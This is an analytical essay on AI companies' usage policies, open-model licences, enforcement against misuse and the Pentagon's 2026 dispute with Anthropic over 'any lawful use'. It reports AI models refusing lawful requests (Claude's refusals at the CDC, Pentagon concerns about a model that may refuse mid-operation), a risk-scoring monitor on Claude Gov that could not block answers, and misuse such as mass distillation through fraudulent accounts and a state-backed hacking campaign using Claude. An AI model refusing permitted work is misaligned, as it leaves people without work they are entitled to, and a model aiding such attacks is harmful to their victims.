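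OpenAI's approvals work much like export licences, since each covers only one partner, one use and one set of conditions. An army with approval might use a model to help find targets, while an arms dealer without it could not use ChatGPT to buy rifles. OpenAI prohibits mass domestic surveillance and the use of force without "appropriate human judgment", but not targeting or offensive operations as such. It asks that people decide in advance what kind of target a system may engage, where and for how long, but they need not approve each action.

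### Changes on military and political use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then deleted the second phrase but kept a ban on using its service to develop or use weapons, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). A spokesman said the company wanted a clearer policy and the chance to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. He would not say whether the new ban on harm covered all military use.

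An army clerk who used ChatGPT to process a fuel order was arguably breaking the rules under the old wording but probably not under the new wording, even if the fuel might go into a bomber. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written about these risks with OpenAI researchers, told The Intercept that the earlier policy plainly ruled out military work, while the later one stressed flexibility and legality.

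In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Sarah Shoker argues that AI companies keep these policies vague and change them often so that executives can preserve "optionality". Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and often gave feedback on such policies. Her example is a Pentagon drone-swarm trial that used OpenAI's openly available models to turn voice commands into digital instructions. The company said the trial would have to comply with its usage policy. Whether it did depends on whether the voice software counts as part of the weapon, which the policy left unclear. OpenAI's current principles are more specific, but they refer to "appropriate" human judgment, which still leaves a lot to whoever decides what is appropriate.

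Google's change in February 2025 applied to its own conduct, not its customers'. After employee protests over Project Maven in 2018, it had promised not to pursue weapons, or surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) reports that Google replaced the promise with a commitment to human oversight and due diligence. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that the deletion came weeks into Donald Trump's second presidency. Google had rewritten its rules for customers two months earlier, which its *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes as a simplification that added no new policies.

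SpaceXSI has had less to remove. xAI used the same clause on biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons in January 2025.

Anthropic loosened its rules on political uses, while OpenAI kept a broad ban. Anthropic had consistently prohibited political lobbying and campaigning, according to its *Updating our Usage Policy*. In September 2025 it narrowed the ban to deception, disruption of democratic processes, and voter and campaign targeting, to allow ordinary political discussion and research (*Usage policy update*).

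OpenAI's ban depends on scale. The company's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* lets a campaign use ChatGPT to draft a speech for the candidate, but not to write emails to voters, even if a person checks each one before sending it. The boundary is fairly clear as written, but a paragraph for a speech and a paragraph for an email may look the same in OpenAI's logs.

### Limits that protect the company's business

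Most of these rules aim to prevent harm, but some protect the company's income. The clearest example is the ban on using a model to build a rival. SpaceXSI forbids customers to develop machine-learning models, or any other products, that compete with it. An early version of Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* barred using its services to develop any machine-learning model. Anthropic requires permission to train any AI model on Claude's outputs.

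The commercial reason is distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one to imitate the answers. This costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. The developer uses what it bought to make its own supply, as a farmer does by replanting patented soybeans.

OpenAI also gives a safety reason: a model trained on its outputs can pick up abilities without the safeguards. That concern is real, but the rule separates rivals from customers more closely than it separates unsafe models from safe ones. It bans training models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" OpenAI's own. A model that did not compete with OpenAI could also inherit dangerous abilities, and one that did might have excellent safeguards.

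Rivals have a strong motive to break these terms. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A busy programmer could also produce the average of nearly 700 exchanges per account, so Anthropic had to look at groups of accounts as well as individual ones.

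One clause fits neither purpose. Anthropic now forbids "sustained and needless" cruelty towards the models themselves.

### Licences for models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a licence is its main way to limit use. Researchers proposed Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL, for this purpose in 2018. In 2022 BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, released its language model BLOOM under one, and the image generator Stable Diffusion came out under a similar licence soon afterwards. These licences let anyone use, change and sell the model, except for forbidden purposes such as giving medical advice and making fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. Because of these restrictions, the licences do not meet the Open Source Definition.

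Anyone who passes on Stable Diffusion must impose the same limits on the next person, including for altered versions. Its licence also treats a model as derived if someone trains it on the original's outputs to make it perform similarly. That reaches much further than the uniform agreement for biological materials, which lets laboratories sell most of what they make using someone else's cells. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also extends its limits to derived models. Stable Diffusion's licence reserves a right to restrict forbidden uses remotely, though the model's makers have no connection to a copy on somebody's own computer.

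Large developers have mostly written their own terms or used none. The table gives each model's release date because a company can change its licence with its next release. Newer models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4, may carry different terms.

| Model | Limits on harmful use | Commercial limits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | None; standard MIT licence | None |
| Meta's Llama 4 (April 2025) | A list including weapons, military use and espionage | Separate licence for companies with over 700 million monthly users |
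| Alibaba's Qwen3 (April 2025) | None; standard Apache licence | None |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 (July 2025) | None; modified MIT licence | The largest commercial products must display the model's name |
| Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | None; standard Apache licence | None |
| Amazon's Ergo (December 2026) | A list including fraud and cyberattacks; human oversight for major decisions | Separate contract for larger hosting companies |

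Ergo's commercial limit applies to companies that sell others access to the model and have revenue of more than $20 million in 12 months. Cornelißen explains that the revenue of the whole corporate group counts. A firm that earned $50 million from furniture and $10,000 from hosting Ergo would need a contract, while a furniture shop that used Ergo in its own help chat would not. Amazon can police this limit because hosting companies have to advertise, but it has no comparable way to find someone using a private copy for fraud.

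DeepSeek's licence for its V3 model of December 2024 borrowed from the RAIL texts and forbade military use "in any way". A month later the company released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no use limits, and in March 2025 it released the next version of V3 under that licence too. Users could then avoid the military ban by choosing the newer version.

Meta's experience with Llama shows how little a ban on military use does on its own. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from an institute of the People's Liberation Army, had built a military intelligence tool on an older Llama model. Meta said the use was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it could not take the model back. A few days later Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors, in effect making an exception to the ban.

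### Whether the limits survive copying

Use limits had become common by the end of 2023, when McDuff and colleagues counted roughly 40,000 software and model repositories with responsible AI licences. Not all of these licences were chosen independently, since people who adapt a restricted model are supposed to keep its licence.

Many developers who build on a model do not keep its licence restrictions. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced family trees among about 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using developers' own records of which model they had started from. Licences tended to become more permissive as models passed from one developer to the next, often in breach of the original licence. Jewitt and colleagues (2025) followed models into applications on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that developers dropped restrictive clauses in 35.5% of these moves. If terms were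 lost at that rate at every handover, they would survive three handovers about 27% of the time (0.645³).

Neither study shows that anyone later did something forbidden. A student who ticks the wrong box on a website has broken the licence without harming anybody, but the next person to download the model never sees the original limits and so cannot agree to them.

That matters because the maker may have only a contract to rely on. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that copyright probably does not protect a model's weights. American copyright requires a human author, but an automated process sets the weights, which may be hundreds of billions of numbers. Developers could reply that they choose the data and the training method creatively. Those choices may qualify the training code for protection, but they determine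 the individual weights only indirectly.

If copyright doesn't protect a model's weights, copying them doesn't infringe it, so the developer has no copyright permission to grant or limit through a licence. A person who clicked "accept" may still be bound by contract, but someone who got a copy elsewhere is not, because under the privity rule a contract binds only its parties. Henderson and Lemley add that federal copyright law might override the contract too if it recreates a right that copyright withholds. They expect bans on training competing models to do worse in court than bans on harmful use.

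Even if copyright protects model weights, the World of Warcraft case makes it harder for a developer to enforce use limits through copyright. A ban on using a model for fraud looks more like Blizzard's ban on bots, which the court treated as only a contractual promise, than like a limit on distributing copies. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had tried to enforce such terms in court. Companies that run models on their own servers had not needed to, because they could close a user's account without going to court.

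### What the companies have caught

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The figure shows that the company enforces its terms, but it counts spammers and people in unsupported countries alongside serious criminals, and it doesn't show how many offenders went unnoticed. Even so, most companies used to disclose less. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that, of ten leading developers examined in 2023, all published their rules, three explained how they enforced them, and two gave users any reason when they did so.

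The companies' reports on misuse give a better idea of what monitoring can do. In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. The group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic noticed in mid-September, spent ten days tracing the operation, closed accounts as it found them, and warned the victims. No maker of downloaded software could have done that, although Anthropic was too late for the first victims. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of abusers since February 2024. Both companies choose which cases to publish, and their reports leave out any misuse they failed to detect.

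Attackers can also get AI elsewhere. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. It said attacks had become cheaper largely because of widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who resell access to a company's models without permission. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that the agency saw no new kinds of weakness and thought the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

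A reseller hides the real customer from the AI company, much as wholesalers hid Nevada's prisons from drug makers. Anthropic bans unauthorised resale, and since November OpenAI has required its approval for any service that gives others direct access to its models. The British account fits the idea that usage policies push attackers towards open models and resellers, but does not prove it, because a criminal might choose an open model just to save money.

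Ordinary customers can also switch fairly easily. A developer whose program sends requests to Claude can often redirect them to another model with modest changes, though the program then needs retesting. Besides models from the four companies compared above, the results Amazon (2026) published with Ergo include seven open-weight models, among them Amazon's own, but not DeepSeek. On one programming test, the open Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3%) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (71.2%). On a test of scientific work the order reversed, with Astra at 67.9%, Opus at 61.2% and Kimi at 35.7%. A customer whom Anthropic cut off could therefore replace Claude for a lot of programming, but would lose much more by moving scientific work to an open model.

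## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over "any lawful use"

In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to let it use Claude for every lawful purpose or lose the Pentagon's business. Anthropic insisted on keeping its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about whether it could do so.

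### Limits that Anthropic could not enforce

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the terms of use. By January 2026 national security customers could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target, decide to attack it and launch the weapon itself.

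For a long time the limits did not worry the Pentagon. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Lin found that the limits on Claude Gov were "purely contractual". Anthropic can block an answer or close an account on its public service. Claude Gov had a monitoring tool that scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not stop an answer. Anthropic also could not read the Pentagon's requests, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. If an officer had used Claude Gov to search millions of Americans' phone records, Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told it.

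Claude's trained refusals are separate from the contract. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) because the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin's ruling relied heavily on Anthropic's inability to enforce the contract, while the appeals court that later ruled for the Pentagon was more concerned with training.

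A limit still mattered to both sides even if Anthropic could not enforce it technically. The contractors that supplied Claude had agreed to it, so a forbidden use could put them in breach. If Anthropic learned of a breach, it could also decline to supply the next model.

### The memo and the ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

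On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that request general policy. In a memo on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. Legal limits still apply under such a clause, but the supplier can no longer add stricter ones. If Congress later permits a use it now forbids, the clause will allow that use too.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was meanwhile exchanging drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael later said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. He called this a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage limits.

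A second incident made Michael more suspicious. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. The government's record does not show whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei told the Pentagon before it acted that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

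Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct companies' production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

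Lin thought the two threats were inconsistent, since the designation treated Claude as a danger and the threat to use the Defense Production Act treated it as essential. A department can fear a supplier because it depends on that supplier, so the threats do not strictly contradict each other. But using the Act would have kept Claude inside the systems that the designation was supposed to protect.

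Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, his declaration would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll.

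Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws on 3 March. Anthropic received the notices on 4 March, the same day Michael emailed Amodei about their latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Claude.

### Two arguments about reliability

The Pentagon argues that it cannot plan an operation around software that may refuse to work. A missile can also fail, but not because its maker disapproves of the target. If a headquarters sent Claude 2,000 requests during an attack and the model wrongly refused one in 500, four requests would fail, and nobody could know in advance which ones.

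The Pentagon also depends on its supplier for new versions, because a model that it tests and keeps unchanged soon falls behind. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). If Anthropic could insist on two limits now, it might insist on more after the Pentagon had built its systems around Claude. Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

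These concerns are serious, but many of them apply to every AI company. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its first explanation was that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle, but the evidence showed that Anthropic had no access to installed models. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version. The Pentagon and cloud companies test each version before using it, although no test can cover everything a model might do.

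Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets by itself. If a model examined 10,000 civilian vehicles and wrongly identified 1% of them as military targets, it would mark 100 for attack. Human reviewers who caught nine in ten of these mistakes would reduce that number to ten. Anthropic did not object to partly autonomous weapons, and it offered to work with the Pentagon on making fully autonomous ones more reliable.

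The Pentagon can reply that it is better able than a software company to judge whether a weapon works. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, partly because a person may be too slow to stop a swarm of incoming missiles. Neither side could judge alone whether a weapon that uses Claude works, because Anthropic knows more about how Claude fails and the Pentagon knows more about the conditions in which it would use the model.

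Anthropic's argument about surveillance was less about errors than about a gap in the law. American agencies can buy location and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant. Reading millions of these records once took more analysts than any agency had, but an AI system could combine them into a profile of almost anyone. Amodei told the Pentagon that existing law "was not written to address" this change. That is a reason to change the law, and Anthropic was in effect asking to restrict this use by contract until Congress acted. The company also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so its case was moral as well as technical.

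A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. The two sides therefore disagreed more about who could rule out these uses than about whether the Pentagon planned them.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Hegseth's post, and later published parts of the contract. The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". It also bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so this clause forbids nothing where none of those requires human control. OpenAI said the contract tied the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, even if they later became looser, but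 this was not clear from the published excerpts.

After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause in early March that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The clause covers personal data that the government buys, which was Amodei's main example, so it appears to forbid something that existing law might allow. However, the same sentence refers to consistency with applicable laws, and the meaning of "intentionally" could be disputed. OpenAI said the agreement did not cover intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which would need a separate one.

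The excerpts do not name anyone outside the Pentagon who decides whether a use is lawful. In practice, the Pentagon's own lawyers would decide first. OpenAI could object, or end the contract if it thought the Pentagon had violated the terms.

OpenAI has more technical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, because it runs its own filters in the cloud. A filter could, for example, block a request to compile files on a list of protesters. OpenAI also argued that its models could not control a fully autonomous weapon because they would not run on the weapon. Keeping the models in the cloud rules out a drone that carries the model, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them to a drone.

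Fortune reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees the government would not force the company to make a model do something it had refused. If that is right, OpenAI kept a power that had alarmed the Pentagon when Anthropic held it. OpenAI has not published the whole contract, so outsiders cannot tell what its employees can see on classified networks, how its filters are set, or what happens when a filter blocks something the Pentagon considers lawful.

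### Later deals and a clause for civilian agencies

Other companies accepted similar wording. The Information reported in April that Google's classified agreement allowed any lawful government purpose. The agreement stated that the system was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with companies including OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use".

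These deals made it easier to replace Claude. As of September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The move still took more than half a year, far longer than it takes to redirect an ordinary program to another company's model.

The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for civilian agencies, proposed its own clause in March 2026. The draft would license agencies to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and forbid the systems from refusing work because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". It therefore covers how the model behaves as well as how agencies may use it. A company could delete every limit from its contract and still be in breach if its model refused a lawful request, as the commercial version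 of Claude did at the CDC.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two laws Hegseth had used require challenges to be filed in different courts. Judge Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August.

The 2010 law before Lin lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier to protect its national security systems from the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage them, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" them. She read this as aimed at covert acts. A company that openly insists on a contract term is doing nearly the opposite, since the buyer knows about the limit and can buy elsewhere.

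She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. The law allows an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them. The Pentagon could, for instance, have stopped buying Claude. Its rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. He did so on 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth had announced the decision.

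Lin ruled that the government had also violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The company had imposed the same limits for two years without anyone calling it a security risk. Hegseth first threatened the designation after newspapers had reported on the dispute, and Michael complained in his memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

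The government answered that Anthropic's refusal to sign would have led to the same result without any publicity. Lin rejected this partly because the government had itself argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed. If so, signing would not have removed the risk.

Finally, she held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. The company could have explained that it had no way to switch off an installed model.

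The government did not defend Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute authorised it. Lin also blocked agencies from carrying out Trump's order, though she rejected a separate claim that he had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier but struck down the penalties the Pentagon had added, which Anthropic estimated could cost the company several billion dollars in 2026.

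### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The second case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI supply during an active military conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

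The 2018 law at issue in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, or "otherwise manipulate" it, to "deny" or disrupt its function. In that case, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admitted building restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once.

Katsas defined "manipulate" as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to grant or allow it, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case. Neither definition depends on motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns what a company does, not why.

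Anthropic's lack of a remote switch did not persuade the majority either. It reasoned that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems that "remain trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. The majority also did not require Hegseth to examine every possible use of Claude by every contractor before choosing "a clean break".

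On the constitutional claims, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. It found that notice after the exclusion was sufficient because the Pentagon had needed to act quickly. Anthropic had since made its case to the Pentagon and lost in June, so earlier notice would have made no difference.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the law, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so requires deliberate, deceptive subversion. By the same reasoning, a rule against anyone who may "slash, deface or otherwise alter" a painting would not ordinarily apply to the museum's restorer. The majority's best reply is that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the acts on its list, which suggests that the others do not all require malice.

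Henderson's argument about consequences is harder to answer. Every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so they all "manipulate" their products as the majority defines the word. OpenAI's cloud filters would fit the definition even better than Claude Gov did. Whether a company is labeled a security risk would then depend largely on whether the Pentagon likes its terms. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

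### Why the two courts disagreed

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law. The seemingly small differences in wording determined whether an openly stated limit could count as a supply-chain risk.

| | 2010 law, before Judge Lin | 2018 law, before the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who may create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest act covered | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
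| Broadest effect covered | "Otherwise degrade" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies use |
| Where a supplier can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The statutes explain only part of the disagreement. Both courts applied the same First Amendment, but Lin found retaliation for speech and the D.C. Circuit found a contract dispute. They differed partly because Lin was also reviewing Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, which went well beyond buying software and came with insults about the company's politics. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion under the 2018 law. Even so, the two courts drew different conclusions about why the same officials acted in the same week.

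For now Anthropic remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain, but Hegseth's wider ban has no effect. An aircraft maker could use Claude to design an airliner, but not in work for the Pentagon that the exclusion covers. The government also continued to deal with Anthropic outside the exclusion. Lin noted news reports that, about six weeks after the designation, the NSA, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, an Anthropic model good at finding security flaws.

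On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. The company argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier supports the request in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's records describe a different kind of threat.

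By 20 November, the D.C. Circuit had not announced whether it would rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and agreeing to rehear the case would not decide who wins it.

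### Missile makers and software sellers

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His supporters add that no missile maker has such a veto and that voters have no control over Anthropic's board. The first claim is right as far as the public record shows, and the second is also right.

The term "veto" is less accurate as a description of what Anthropic could do. A veto lets its holder stop a particular decision, and Anthropic could neither see the Pentagon's decisions nor stop them. It had set two limits in advance, and the Pentagon had worked within them for two years. The closest thing to a veto was the exception that Michael said he would have to request by telephone, which he would need only for uses the contract already ruled out.

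Claude also differs from a missile in ways that support each side's argument. A missile's maker accepts its narrow purpose by building it, but the same Claude model can summarise a maintenance manual or monitor a city, so Anthropic had more reason to distinguish between uses. However, an AI customer has more reason to worry about what its supplier will demand next, because it needs a new model every few months, while a missile stays much the same for years after delivery.

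Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, makes the opposite comparison. She notes that contractors routinely restrict what the government may do with their products through ordinary commercial terms, which the Pentagon usually has to accept when it buys software sold to the public. A licence may cap the number of users, forbid reverse engineering, or rule out uses the maker has not tested. So it was not unusual for a supplier to attach limits to a sale, and doing so does not make a company a saboteur.

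Courts enforce such terms even against the armed forces, though usually only by awarding money. In 2021 the Federal Circuit held that the US Navy had infringed a German company's copyright by copying its 3D graphics program onto hundreds of thousands of computers without using the agreed software to count users. A court later awarded the company $154,400, a small fraction of what it had asked for.

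That case also shows where Tillipman's comparison is weaker. Most commercial terms protect the seller's income, and the Navy could have complied with them by paying for more copies, but a ban on autonomous warfare rules out a category of military action however much the Pentagon pays. The purchasing rules also let officials reject a licence that does not meet the government's needs, and the Pentagon decided that it needed every lawful use. Tillipman's point supports Anthropic's right to offer Claude with limits, but it does not mean the Pentagon has to buy it on those terms.
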